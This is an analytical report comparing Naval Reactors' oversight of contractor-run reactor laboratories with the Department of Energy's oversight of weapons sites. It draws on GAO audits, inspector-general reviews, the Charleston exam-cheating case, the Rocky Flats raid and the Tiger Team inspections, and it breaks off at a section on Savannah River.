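# Why Naval Reactors' oversight of contractor laboratories outperformed the Department of Energy's oversight of the weapons laboratories

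## Two systems for overseeing contractor-run nuclear sites

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the US Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for the reactors aboard American submarines and aircraft carriers and for the laboratories that design those reactors. The Department of Energy also owns the laboratories and factories that make nuclear weapons, and the sites that earlier weapons work contaminated. In both cases, companies, universities and non-profit organisations run the sites under contract, and federal officials oversee them.

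The two groups have very different reputations. The Government Accountability Office, or GAO (the General Accounting Office until 2004), audits the executive branch for Congress. It put the department's oversight of contractors on its list of high-risk government activities in 1990, and GAO's *DOE Contracting* (2026) shows it was still there in August 2026. But GAO (1991) looked into allegations of unsafe conditions at the naval laboratories and found no basis for them. The comparison also interests people outside the nuclear field, because any programme that hires private laboratories for dangerous government work, including a government AI project, would need overseers.

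### The contract

At a government-owned, contractor-operated site, the government owns the land, buildings and equipment, while a company employs the workforce and runs daily operations. The Department of Energy usually does this through management and operating contracts, which it uses to carry out 90 per cent of its mission, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026).

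The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* (2026), part of the rulebook for federal purchasing, sets out when an agency may use a management and operating contract. The government must own or control the site, and the site must mainly serve the agency's own major programmes. The work must be long-term and largely separate from the contractor's other business. The contractor may not decide basic policy or exercise regulatory powers.

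The government often can't switch contractors when it is dissatisfied, because the work needs rare expertise and continuity. The regulation therefore tells contracting officers to secure broad and continuing rights to step into technical and managerial decisions, and to review each contract at least every five years. Changing contractors at the weapons laboratories and plants also has a limited effect, because most contractor employees keep their jobs when a new company takes over. These sites had more than 55,000 contractor employees and about 1,900 federal ones when the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020) appeared. Where competition can't discipline the contractor, federal staff have to do so through oversight.

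The government reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and pays a fee on top, so it generally bears the risk of cost overruns.

The naval laboratories work under the same arrangement. In July 2018, the Department of Energy awarded Fluor Marine Propulsion, a subsidiary of the engineering company Fluor, a contract for the "management and operation" of the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, which comprises Bettis, Knolls and their associated sites. The contract includes the department's standard reporting clause for management and operating contractors. Its estimated cost was $8.5 billion for the first five years and another $8.5 billion for an optional five more, to September 2028. Fluor says the government has since taken up the option. Naval Reactors chose the company by open competition and valued this contract and a parallel Navy contract at about $30 billion combined over ten years (Naval Reactors,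 2018).

The contracts differ in one term, the fee. Fluor's is a fixed sum, which the department writes into the contract each year and does not adjust if costs differ from the estimate. At the weapons laboratories, much of the fee is an award fee, which depends on an annual rating. The contractors at Livermore and Sandia earned about 91 and 92 per cent of their award fees for fiscal 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*. A panel of six federal employees argued against such fees in 2022, according to Defense Daily's *Ditch Award Fees For Prime Contractors; M&O Parent Cos. of Little Help*. Today's cleanup contracts at Hanford and Los Alamos take a similar form, with reimbursed costs and award or incentive fees.

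The contract form alone cannot explain why one group of sites has the better record. In both groups, the government owns the plant, reimburses the company's costs, and has the right to intervene. The difference in fees could matter, but it is the opposite of what a believer in incentives would expect, since the laboratories with the better reputation are the ones whose fee doesn't depend on a rating.

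### The sites and their work

Bettis, near Pittsburgh, and Knolls, near Schenectady, New York, research and design naval reactors, and each looks after the reactors it designed. In 1990 each employed about 2,400 people, and together they had nine prototype reactors on land, seven of them operating, at sites in New York, Connecticut and Idaho. Sailors train on these before they go to sea, and GAO found the sites operating around the clock in conditions as close as possible to a ship's. Used fuel from the fleet goes to a facility in Idaho. Naval Reactors now has four sites and remains responsible for cleaning them up. GAO's *Environmental Liabilities* (2026) reports that Naval Reactors has brought in Environmental Management, the department's cleanup office, to manage that work.

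The weapons sites are more varied. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the first atomic bombs and is still one of three weapons laboratories. It is also becoming a production site. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining* lists a $1.9 billion project there to install equipment for making 30 plutonium pits (the cores of nuclear weapons) a year. Rocky Flats, near Denver, made pits for the Cold War stockpile until 1989, and the plant no longer exists. Hanford, in Washington State, produced plutonium from the Second World War until the late 1980s, and since then its main work has been cleanup. Y-12, in Tennessee, enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and still processes uranium for weapons.

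The two systems oversee different kinds of work. A prototype reactor crew repeatedly runs a well-understood machine by established procedure. People at the weapons sites have had to handle plutonium in glove boxes, run experiments and dig up waste that nobody properly recorded. Some of the difference in results could come from the work rather than the oversight, and this uncertainty affects all the evidence.

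### Who answers for the naval laboratories

In 1990 Naval Reactors had a short line of responsibility. General Electric ran Knolls, which was overseen by a Naval Reactors field office (government staff stationed at the contractor's site) in Schenectady. Westinghouse ran Bettis, which was overseen by a field office in Pittsburgh. These offices administered the contracts, audited the contractors and kept representatives at every prototype site. Both reported through one headquarters in Virginia to an admiral who was also a Deputy Assistant Secretary of Energy.

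That person's authority rests on Executive Order 12344, which President Reagan issued on 1 February 1982, as Admiral Hyman Rickover, the programme's founder, left office. Congress wrote the order into law in 1984, and it now appears in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code. A single director heads the programme in both departments. The director, who may be a civilian or a naval officer, must have a technical background in naval nuclear propulsion and the President's approval. The term is eight years, and the Secretaries of Energy and the Navy can shorten or extend it only if both agree. The director directly supervises Bettis, Knolls and the prototypes, and is responsible for naval reactors from first research to final disposal. The director also sets and enforces the standards for reactor safety and radiation, has a say in choosing and training the people who run the plants,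 and has direct access to both Secretaries. Reagan's stated purpose was to preserve the existing structure, and the order mainly protected it from future reorganisation.

Since a reorganisation in 2000, Naval Reactors has belonged to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that runs the weapons programme, and its director has also held the title of Deputy Administrator. The director now reports to the Secretary of Energy through the NNSA Administrator, but the law gives the Administrator little authority over Naval Reactors. The director keeps direct access to the Secretary, and *Administrator for Nuclear Security*, the section of the U.S. Code that lists the Administrator's powers, excludes the director's functions under the executive order. Fluor now runs both laboratories, and a single Naval Reactors Laboratory Field Office administers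 the contract.

Naval Reactors is part of the Department of Energy, so the comparison is between two parts of one department, under one Secretary. Any explanation that blames the department as a whole has to account for Naval Reactors' success and for its exemptions. Congress barred the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at the weapons sites, from naval reactor facilities. The department's order on managing large projects also does not directly bind the naval laboratories, though GAO notes that they use similar procedures.

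### Who answers for the weapons sites

In 1990 the Department of Energy's weapons sites had a longer chain of oversight than Naval Reactors' laboratories. The University of California ran Los Alamos, Martin Marietta ran Y-12, Westinghouse ran Hanford, and the engineering company EG&G had just taken over Rocky Flats from Rockwell. At Los Alamos the contractor dealt with a local area office, which answered to a regional operations office in Albuquerque, which answered to Washington. Operations offices at Oak Ridge and Richland covered Y-12 and Hanford. At headquarters, an Assistant Secretary for Defense Programs directed weapons work, a new environmental office directed waste and cleanup, and an office for environment, safety and health checked on the other two. A single site could have to deal with all three.

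Today a company called Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, overseen by an on-site NNSA field office that is under NNSA headquarters. But the accountable official is hard to identify. The U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Defense Programs* section makes the Deputy Administrator responsible for directing, managing and overseeing the weapons laboratories and factories. The President appoints this official with the Senate's consent, and the section sets no term of office. The NNSA Administrator, however, is responsible for safety and for the contracts. Congress originally required the head of each laboratory and plant to report to the Deputy Administrator, but repealed that requirement in December 2001.

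Under the Department of Energy's current project order, the Deputy Secretary approves each stage of construction projects that will cost $750 million or more, and the NNSA Administrator approves each stage of those between $100 million and $750 million. Both may delegate the decision. In March 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed that the order be loosened, but by March 2026 the revision was on hold.

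The National Academies panel found that the roles of field office, contractor and headquarters were still somewhat ambiguous, increasingly so at lower levels of the organisation. Some bench scientists complained that they could not tell whose approval they needed. These findings come from interviews and discussion groups, which give little indication of how often the confusion did damage. The panel also thought relations had clearly improved since 2014.

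Cleanup has a separate line of authority. At Hanford, the Central Plateau Cleanup Company, one of the site's contractors, answers to Environmental Management's field office, which answers to Environmental Management headquarters. Los Alamos has both lines, since Environmental Management has its own contractor and field office there for the old contamination. Cleanup contractors must also run what the department calls a contractor assurance system to find, report and fix their own problems. The government relies partly on these systems to know what is happening at a site. As GAO explains, the field office is supposed to inspect more or less often depending on how well the contractor's system works, though it must still check safety controls at nuclear facilities itself.

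### What "outperformed" could mean

A site can be safe and ruinously expensive, or punctual and filthy. Four measures therefore need to stay apart.

Safety here means how much harm the work does to workers and the public, and how close it comes to doing more. Radiation doses are the easiest part to compare because they can be measured against a common standard. At the time of GAO's 1991 audit, the federal limit for a worker was 5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year, and Naval Reactors had set its own limit at 2 rem. Serious accidents are too rare for their numbers to show much, so much of the evidence concerns precautions. Counts of deficiencies need particular care, because a long list can result from thorough inspection as well as from poor safety at the site.

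Environmental control covers current releases from a site, the contractor's handling of waste, and contamination left in the ground from earlier decades. An overseer deserves more credit or blame for current practice than for a leaking landfill it inherited.

The cost and schedule measure compares a project's final cost and completion date with the baseline officials approved beforehand. Under the department's project order, officials set the baseline once the scope, cost and completion date are firm enough to approve. Confusing the baseline with earlier estimates, made while the project was still being planned, can make an overrun look much larger or smaller than it was.

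The last measure is delivery of the product. For the naval laboratories, the product is reactors that work at sea and sailors who can run them. For the weapons laboratories and factories, it is a stockpile that, according to a GAO review of their research facilities, they maintain and modernise without relying on explosive testing. At Hanford it is cleaner land, so delivery is nearly the same measure as schedule. Delivery is probably the hardest of the four measures to compare fairly, because the Navy finds out every day whether its reactors work, whereas the United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and has to base its confidence in the stockpile on calculation, experiment and inspection.

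## What safety audits found at the naval laboratories

Most of the evidence about safety at the naval laboratories comes from three outside reviews. GAO (1980) investigated complaints about a training reactor at Windsor, Connecticut. A decade later, GAO examined both laboratories and their prototype reactors. In 2016, the Department of Energy's inspector general audited the documents that set safety limits for the laboratories' nuclear facilities.

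Complaints prompted all three reviews. An auditor who starts from a complaint can find out whether it is true, but may learn little about problems that nobody reported. GAO's second review is the most informative because it examined much more than the complaints.

### How the auditors tested the complaints

Windsor was one of eight naval prototype facilities in 1980 and was used only to train sailors. Two former instructors made 17 allegations about it. They described valves that leaked radioactive water and steam, exposure to asbestos dust, frequent malfunctions that shut the plant down, and improper disposal of contaminated material.

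GAO found no basic weakness in health and safety at the site. Five of the 17 allegations involved breaches of procedure, all of which the site had dealt with by the time of the inquiry. None exposed anyone to radiation, but one could have caused a serious injury.

The inquiry took place about a year after the events, which had lasted between a few minutes and a few days. There was little left to inspect, so the investigators relied on Windsor's own records and on interviews with people assigned there, and warned that this limited their results. The other 12 allegations may have been false, true but within the rules, or true but missing from the records.

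The second review had much more to investigate. In August 1989 Representative Mike Synar, who chaired a House subcommittee on environment and energy, asked GAO to study the naval laboratories. People had alleged that workers at Knolls had received too much radiation, that reactor designs were unsafe, and that the laboratory mishandled asbestos and waste. Synar was also concerned that the programme had historically received little outside oversight, and he asked whether it was using secrecy to hide embarrassing problems.

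GAO's auditors worked from January 1990 to February 1991 and had full access to classified information. They sent a memorandum to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone who knew of a problem to contact an office in Albany at weekends or after working hours. Workers could therefore speak to the auditors without going through their managers. The auditors also took information from the Government Accountability Project, which supports whistleblowers, and from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. GAO didn't report how many employees replied to the memorandum, and it described no similar appeal at Bettis.

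The auditors then combined their own measurements with checks of the programme's records. The main checks by GAO were as follows.

| What the auditors checked | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air samples from places likely to contain asbestos | 57 | No statistically significant amount of asbestos |
| Exposure files of permanent radiation workers | 153 | Test results entered properly |
| Bettis incidents that might have put radioactive material inside someone's body | 16 | No internal exposure |
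| Shipments of radioactive waste, followed on paper | 17 | Records complete from start to finish |
| Shipments of chemical waste, followed on paper | 61 | Records complete from start to finish |
| Incident reports from the prototype reactors | Over 1,700 of over 12,000 | No accident that damaged reactor fuel |

GAO had testified many times about the department's problems, but on 25 April 1991 it told Congress that it was "a pleasure" to discuss "a positive program in DOE" (GAO 1991). That history makes the praise more credible, since GAO had no obvious reason to be lenient with one part of the department. The full report followed in August and made no recommendations.

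Some of the checks can't support conclusions about the laboratories as a whole. For example, the auditors picked the 153 exposure files by judgement rather than at random, so the files can reveal a problem but can't show how common errors are in the rest. Even if the 57 air samples had come from random places, clean results in all of them would still have been compatible with asbestos in the air at about one place in twenty.

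The auditors were also not fully independent of the laboratories. When an employee told them that an area at Knolls was contaminated enough to need warning signs, they surveyed it themselves, but with instruments that Knolls provided. They found contamination far below the level that required signs. Knolls had already cleaned the area, which had once been more contaminated. At Bettis, they found a contaminated spot smaller than a dime on the floor of a building that the laboratory had supposedly cleaned. The spot was within federal standards but above the laboratory's own limit, and Bettis removed it immediately.

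### Radiation doses and reactor accidents

Workers' radiation doses are the best-documented part of the record. GAO examined exposure information going back to 1967 and found no evidence that anyone had exceeded the federal limit of 5 rem a year. Nobody had exceeded Naval Reactors' own 2 rem limit since 1984.

The auditors also noted that the programme's reported doses were lower overall than those at commercial nuclear plants and at other Department of Energy sites. The three reviews make few other direct comparisons between the naval laboratories and the rest of the department. But the auditors did not adjust the doses for the different work at these sites. Trainees at a prototype stand outside a heavily shielded compartment that nobody may enter while the reactor is running, so good oversight alone does not explain the low doses.

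The dose records look fairly reliable. Radiation workers wore badges that the laboratories normally read every month, and they had periodic lung scans and urine tests for radioactive material inside the body. Specialists at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian reactors, told the auditors that these scans and tests were more extensive than those at most commercial plants.

The auditors' evidence had two gaps. The first prototypes began running in the early 1950s, more than a decade before the start of the exposure records that the auditors used. The auditors also didn't see the permanent files of some subcontractor workers. After five of the 16 incidents at Bettis, Naval Reactors reviewed the external doses in the original reports and raised them. It is reassuring that Naval Reactors corrected its own figures upwards, but everyone involved worked for a subcontractor,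 and the auditors never read their permanent files because the site didn't hold them. The auditors did confirm that the employers and the department's central records system had received the corrections.

The nine prototypes had operated for a total of 247 reactor-years by the time of the review (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). GAO found that they had never had a significant nuclear accident, which it defined as one that damaged the fuel.

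That is a good record, but 247 reactor-years is too few to prove that such accidents were very unlikely. Even if the true rate had been one fuel-damaging accident per 100 reactor-years, which would be alarmingly high, there would have been about an 8 per cent chance of seeing none in 247 reactor-years. The prototypes were also small, with a combined power below that of one typical commercial reactor, and they seldom ran at full power during training. NASA (2003) reported more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation for the whole naval programme, but most of that experience came from ships with Navy crews rather than from contractor-run sites.

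The auditors looked at the designs as well as the accident record. A nuclear engineer on their staff reviewed every operating prototype reactor. Naval Reactors had begun adding or upgrading safety systems in 1979 and expected to finish by mid-1991. The engineer concluded that the prototypes would then meet the intent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety criteria.

The word "intent" matters because one Idaho prototype did not directly meet the commission's rule on where reactors may stand. The rule is based on a hypothetical accident that releases 15 per cent of the radioactive products in the fuel, which at this reactor would have given people at the site boundary more than the permitted dose. The commission had reviewed the problem and accepted the site because almost nobody lived nearby and the emergency plans were adequate. In another case, the commission objected that a prototype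 didn't meet its criteria for releases during an accident, and Naval Reactors ordered modifications. Outsiders therefore influenced reactor safety, but Naval Reactors had invited their advice and was not legally bound to accept it.

### Inspections and incident reports

The 1991 review describes how Naval Reactors oversaw its contractors, with three groups inspecting the same work.

The contractors inspected themselves first. At Bettis, a unit responsible for safety, health and the environment audited the laboratory's activities. Within that unit, the safety staff audited radiation control, and the radiation control staff audited their own surveys.

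GAO counted 919 formal audits by Naval Reactors' field offices between January 1988 and December 1990, or about 26 a month across two laboratories and three prototype sites. Whenever an audit found a fault, the contractor had to propose a correction for the field office to approve. The office then checked that the contractor had made the correction.

Between audits, field staff at Knolls inspected the work every day. When they wrote up a fault, the responsible manager had one week to reply with a plan. They also watched two prototype reactors for three hours each week. Some of these visits were unannounced and could come on any of the three daily shifts. If inspectors needed to see documents, they gave half a day's notice so that staff could collect them. Once a quarter they watched the prototypes for 36 hours straight, covering every shift and concentrating on one subject such as maintenance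 or training.

Headquarters, the third group, carried out 28 formal audits between January 1988 and November 1990, roughly one every five weeks, each with four to 20 senior staff. Nine of these audits examined how safely crews ran individual prototypes. Inspectors tested operators' knowledge of the plant, ran emergency drills and inspected the equipment, and they did this at every prototype once every two years. Other teams spent a week on radiation control or examined how the laboratories handled fuel.

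In addition to the inspections, staff at the prototypes had to write an incident report for any departure from procedure or expected performance, however small. The contractor and Naval Reactors reviewed each report and agreed on what to do, and the report stayed open until the contractor had finished the correction.

Most of the reports the auditors read described very minor problems. In one, a worker entered a reactor space without the pocket device that gives an immediate radiation reading. His main badge recorded no exposure, but he had broken procedure. In another, a student removed the wrong fuses and the reactor shut down automatically. The student received more training. Other reports described loose wires, a large crane that high winds had pushed ten feet along its track, and an employee who got a mild electric shock from a vending machine.

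The nine prototypes generated more than 12,000 incident reports over their 247 reactor-years, an average of nearly one a week for each reactor. That average covers almost four decades, so the rate in any one period may have been quite different. Inspectors' findings could be much more frequent. A list the auditors requested for the Idaho site contained 199 radiation-control deficiencies from one month of 1989, all marked as corrected.

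GAO thought the 199 deficiencies found in one month showed how thorough the inspections were, because virtually all of them were minor. Contractor officials said they deliberately concentrated on small faults to prevent large ones. GAO did not test this theory, which would have required comparison with a similar site that had a laxer system. The high count does show that people were looking for faults and recording them.

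The auditors reviewed about 14 per cent of the reports, including every report since the start of 1988, every report since 1983 that Naval Reactors had classed as slightly more significant than the rest, and older reports about particular safety systems or possible environmental risks. This was a sensible way to search a large archive, but for the years before 1988 it depended partly on Naval Reactors' own classification, so the auditors could have missed a serious event that someone had filed as minor.

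Inspection requires technical knowledge, and Naval Reactors employed about 300 engineers at headquarters and in the field to review reactor designs and modifications. The contractors' staff also had unusually extensive training. A prototype shift supervisor needed a technical degree and then at least five years of preparation, with repeated written and oral examinations, while a shift supervisor at a commercial plant needed only a high school diploma and four years of experience and training.

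A NASA team studied the programme twelve years later and described a similar culture. It found that Naval Reactors held its engineers and managers personally responsible for safety, so much so that the programme didn't need a separate safety office. It also found that every relevant technical manager, as well as the programme manager, had to agree to critical decisions. A Naval Reactors official helped write and check the factual sections, so NASA's account is well informed but not an independent audit.

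Recent figures suggest that the system still works, though they come from the programme itself. The *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) gives the programme's rate of recordable injuries and illnesses in 2025 as 0.73 per 200,000 hours worked, against 2.6 for American industry generally in 2024. It lists no work-related deaths at the programme's Department of Energy sites in 40 years. The comparison with industry is generous to the programme, because the naval laboratories employ many engineers and scientists, who face fewer physical dangers than builders or warehouse workers.

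Mueller and colleagues also report that near misses have generally declined for almost 20 years, which they take as a sign that the programme is fixing its problems. They may well be right, but reported near misses can also decline because people have become less willing to report them, and it is impossible to tell which happened from the totals alone.

### Asbestos, buried waste and secrecy

The worst Naval Reactors lapse reported in the 1991 review involved asbestos. Over three months in 1986, Navy personnel directed by Knolls removed asbestos at the Kesselring prototype site in New York. Airborne asbestos exceeded federal exposure limits. No one could measure how much the workers had inhaled, and any illness would probably take years to appear, so Naval Reactors set up a programme to monitor their health.

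Five Naval Reactors representatives investigated and blamed fundamental weaknesses in how Knolls planned, carried out and controlled asbestos work. This is more serious than an individual's mistake because inspectors should be able to see such weaknesses before anyone is exposed. The audit counts begin in 1988, so they don't show how often anyone inspected asbestos work before the lapse.

Knolls responded by building an asbestos programme with procedures and training modelled on its radiation controls. By 1990 its standards were stricter than the federal ones in several respects. For instance, it took action at one-tenth of the airborne concentration that triggered action under federal rules. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1991), a summary of the April testimony, records that Naval Reactors had also approved a ten-year, $68 million programme to remove or stabilise asbestos at all its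 sites. The auditors found torn pipe wrapping and some other exposed asbestos, but considered this normal for sites of that size.

The episode suggests that the naval system was strongest on radiation, where it had concentrated its attention. Asbestos was a well-known hazard in 1986, and Naval Reactors had adopted federal asbestos standards in 1971 even though it was exempt from them. Knolls had the rules, but it didn't control asbestos work as tightly as radioactive work until after the accident.

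Chemical waste followed the same pattern over a longer period. Knolls and Kesselring buried acids, solvents, oils and paint in landfills until 1978. Knolls estimated that it had buried 90 cubic feet of chemical waste a year near the laboratory, and that Kesselring had buried 170. Monitoring wells at Knolls later detected raised levels of lead, chromium and vinyl chloride. At Bettis, groundwater contained the industrial solvent tetrachloroethylene at levels above the drinking-water standard, though laboratory officials said nobody drank the water. The Idaho site listed 68 places that might be hazardous, and later judged that 38 needed no action.

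Some of the radioactive contamination was older than Naval Reactors' involvement. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Department of Energy, researched plutonium separation in two buildings at Knolls. The work left contaminated buildings, underground tanks of radioactive sludge, and soil polluted by leaking drums. At Bettis, small amounts of radioactivity had moved off the site, but the highest reading in the off-site area by the waste site was below 2 per cent of the federal limit for unrestricted use. Like other nuclear sites in those decades, the naval laboratories damaged the environment. Cleaning up naval sites is now estimated to cost $6.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Naval reactor office could save billions partnering with EM* (2026).

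Current waste practice looked much better, and the evidence came from outside regulators as well as Naval Reactors. New York State's environmental department inspected Knolls and Kesselring 24 times between January 1988 and June 1990, sometimes without notice, and tested the water itself. It found nothing reportable. The federal Environmental Protection Agency found two deficiencies in seven inspections at the same sites and one violation in two inspections at Windsor. Pennsylvania issued a notice of violation to Bettis in July 1990 for polluted groundwater, but it concerned past disposal rather than current controls. These results are some of the strongest evidence in the review because the agencies had legal authority and no stake in the programme's reputation.

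Synar had also asked whether Naval Reactors classified documents to hide its problems. GAO read thousands of classified documents, including the reports on the crane and the vending machine, and questioned the status of 11. Naval Reactors agreed that six shouldn't have been classified, and it lowered the restrictions on two more. None of the 11 contained damaging information about health, safety or the environment, while unclassified documents described asbestos problems, chemical spills and radioactive contamination. The auditors concluded that Naval Reactors classified too much out of caution about foreign governments, and that its secrecy had increased public suspicion, especially around Knolls.

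This answers the accusation of a cover-up fairly well. But because of the secrecy, outsiders can't check most of the programme's records themselves and have to rely on the occasional auditor with a security clearance.

### Gaps in the safety documents

The third review concerned safety bases, the documents that analyse a nuclear facility's hazards and set the controls under which it may operate. In August 2015 a former employee complained that Naval Reactors had not prepared an adequate safety basis for all its facilities, had not updated existing documents, and had not followed the department's rules when it made major modifications.

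The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Nuclear Safety at Naval Reactors' Facilities* (2016) rejected the first and third allegations and partly upheld the second. The auditors worked at Bettis and Knolls from January to November 2016 and interviewed officials from Kesselring. They read safety documents, audits and incident reports, spoke to the person who complained, and compared the programme's policies with federal and departmental requirements.

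The auditors' main conclusion was that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate inadequate safety policies, procedures or practices. This is weaker than finding them adequate. The auditors added that their review was limited and might not have revealed every weakness in the programme's controls. Their list of places covered also did not include the Idaho site, where Naval Reactors handles used fuel.

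The partly upheld complaint goes back to 2011, when Naval Reactors compared its own policies with the department's nuclear safety rule, which expressly does not apply to it. It decided that its practices were at least as safe as the rule required, but identified several major differences that deserved further study. By 2016 it had dealt with two of them. It had begun to categorise its facilities by the severity of possible accidents and had created a process for analysing the safety of new facilities during planning.

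Three other differences remained open. Naval Reactors had not fully considered whether to create a single process for safety questions that might require changes to a facility's safety basis, bring each site's safety documents together, or put the technical safety limits in one place where staff could find them. The officials responsible didn't think these issues were urgent, but in an emergency staff may need to find the limits for their equipment quickly.

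A more substantial difference was that some of the programme's safety assessments considered only the radiation the public might receive at the site boundary. The department's standard also required a fuller analysis of the consequences on the site, where the workers are. Naval Reactors was considering whether to adopt that standard.

The employee had raised these concerns inside the programme in May 2015, before resigning in July. According to Naval Reactors, senior managers discussed them several times and wrote an action plan that the employee agreed would be enough. They then postponed the work until 2017 because of higher priorities. Naval Reactors had therefore left some of the gaps open for about six years after finding them itself. At Knolls in 1990, its inspectors had given contractor managers one week to answer a reported fault. Revising safety documents is much harder than answering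 a letter, but the delay suggests that Naval Reactors corrected its own policies more slowly than it expected its contractors to correct their work.

Even so, the problems were modest compared with those elsewhere in the department. A year earlier, the DOE Office of Inspector General had reported that Los Alamos still had significant, long-standing nuclear safety deficiencies. The same office audited both, but the requirements were binding at Los Alamos and only a benchmark for Naval Reactors.

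### Cheating at the Charleston training unit

The most troubling failure came to light through a sailor's report rather than an audit. On 2 February 2014, the sailor told his superiors at the Navy's nuclear training unit in Charleston, South Carolina, that instructors had been cheating on their qualification examinations. The unit trains sailors on reactors aboard former submarines moored at the site.

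*Navy kicks out 34 for nuke cheating ring* (Burns, 2014) reports that the Navy found someone had taken an electronic file of tests and answers from a Navy computer before 2007. The file contained all 600 answers to five versions of the examination for engineering watch supervisors. Sailors shared it through personal email accounts, disks and memory sticks for at least seven years, and also told each other which version to expect.

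Security around the examinations was poor. The unit used the five versions in a predictable order, and the questions had hardly changed since 2004, although the rules required frequent changes. Investigators implicated 78 sailors. Admiral John Richardson, then director of Naval Reactors, later cleared 32 of them. The Navy began discharging 34, suspended the punishment of two more, and kept ten under criminal investigation. The other 46 were about 15 per cent of the unit's roughly 300 instructors.

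Richardson said there had never been any doubt that the reactors were operating safely. Investigators also believed that the cheating was confined to one unit. Bradley (2014) reports in *34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* that the investigators and other Navy teams had carried out more than 950 interviews with over 800 people. The interviews covered several home ports, which gives some support to the belief that the cheating had not spread. But the Navy ran the investigation itself, and an earlier case of cheating had involved a submarine crew in 2010.

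Charleston is only partly a test of how Naval Reactors oversees contractors, because Navy personnel run the site with technical help from the naval laboratories, but it does bear on the auditors' methods. In 1991 GAO called the qualifications and training of reactor staff extremely important to safety, and examinations are central to how the programme establishes those qualifications. An auditor who checked the Charleston unit's examination results in, say, 2010 would probably have seen instructors passing their tests and found nothing wrong. The auditors of the naval laboratories relied on similar records for much of their evidence, including exposure files, incident reports and lists of corrected faults. There is no sign that anyone falsified those records, and inspectors could check some of them against physical conditions, which they couldn't do with a written test.

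The case also exposed a weakness in the habit of reporting small faults. The programme expected a written report when someone pulled the wrong fuse, but for at least seven years it received no report of cheating on its instructors' examinations. According to Bradley, investigators found that 32 people aboard the training ship knew about the cheating. Seven of them said they had kept quiet because they feared the consequences. The sailor who came forward had hesitated too, because he thought so many people were involved. He changed his mind after news of a similar scandal among Air Force missile officers made him more worried about being caught.

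## What audits and accident investigations found at Los Alamos, Hanford and other weapons sites

At about the time GAO cleared the naval laboratories, it told Congress that the weapons complex was "virtually shut-down", with deteriorating buildings, radioactive waste stored for decades, and plants that violated environmental and safety standards. GAO's other work from 1991 shows how unusual the naval result was. Ten days before its April testimony on the naval laboratories, GAO published *More Attention to Health and Safety Needed at Pantex*, about the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons. LegiStorm's *GAO Reports by subject "Atomic energy defense activities"* lists titles from the same year with similar criticism of Rocky Flats, Hanford and the laboratories run by the University of California.

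### The raid on Rocky Flats

On 6 June 1989, FBI agents and Environmental Protection Agency officers searched Rocky Flats. In a 116-page affidavit, the FBI accused both the Department of Energy and its contractor, Rockwell, of illegally dumping and burning hazardous waste and then lying about it, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The affidavit described toxic chemicals in two creeks that led to the drinking water of 285,000 people. Colorado's governor, Roy Romer, said tests showed the water was clean.

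The investigation ended in 1992, when Rockwell pleaded guilty to five felonies and five misdemeanours and agreed to pay $18.5 million, then a record fine for toxic-waste violations. Some grand jurors had wanted to indict individuals at Rockwell and the Energy Department, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Dept. Blasted for Curbs on Nuclear Plant Report* (1993). A House subcommittee complained that prosecutors had ruled out felony charges against individuals and had blamed the crimes on a "culture" at the Energy Department. The Justice Department replied that the settlement was a proper use of its discretion. No trial tested the affidavit's accusations against the Energy Department.

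Rockwell's pay gave it little reason to worry about its overseers. In *Beyond the Buildings at the place called “Rocky Flats”*, a history published by the department, Buffer (2003) writes that the plant's contractors earned their profit on subjective performance ratings and bore little financial risk. Four months after the raid, GAO reported that the award fees at Rocky Flats didn't adequately reflect the plant's environmental and safety problems, which means federal officials had been rating the contractor too generously. It took criminal investigators from outside the department to stop the plant, which never made weapons parts again.

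### The Tiger Teams

Three weeks after the raid, Secretary of Energy James Watkins, a retired admiral, announced that independent teams would inspect the department's main sites. These Tiger Teams usually spent four to six weeks at a site. By July 1992 they had inspected 35 sites and reported 8,715 findings, from rusted drums of hazardous waste to missing procedures. The department and its contractors had already known about many of these problems.

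The sites were slow to correct the faults. GAO reported in March 1993 on the 23 sites whose plans the Secretary had approved a year earlier. They had finished correcting 40 per cent of their 5,088 findings, and had missed the deadline for 44 per cent of the 3,017 corrections due by the end of March 1992. Officials blamed a shortage of resources and overly optimistic deadlines. Argonne, a research laboratory in Illinois, had planned to complete most of its corrections in one year, although such work could take up to seven.

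The department had checked and closed only 64 per cent of the corrections that the sites counted as finished, and had returned another 126 to the contractors for more work. At Hanford, a follow-up team found that the federal field office had approved its own corrections without any independent check. GAO could not determine whether contractors lost award fees for responding slowly to the Tiger Teams, because the fee ratings were too subjective and the response was only a small part of them.

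These numbers can't be compared directly with the naval ones, because no naval laboratory was among the 35 sites and the two systems never faced the same inspectors. The number of findings at a site is also a poor guide to its danger. GAO listed 95 findings at Rocky Flats and 335 at Lawrence Berkeley, a research laboratory that doesn't make weapons. The Department of Energy's *Tiger Team Assessments Seventeen through Thirty-Five* (1992) warns against comparing sites by their number of findings, because a team might record one finding for a missing safety programme and three for a new programme with three gaps.

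The same analysis contains better evidence about oversight, covering the last 19 sites. Only Los Alamos and Sandia in Albuquerque belonged to the weapons office, and most of the others did civilian research or held oil reserves. Many sites had no working system for assessing themselves, and nearly two-thirds had no formal way to identify the underlying causes of their problems. Some audits weren't rigorous enough, and some auditors weren't qualified. These faults were common at civilian sites, so the special difficulty of weapons work can't fully explain them.

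### Reactors at Savannah River

Savannah River, in South Carolina, is the closest technical match for the naval prototypes because contractors there also operated reactors. These reactors made tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons.

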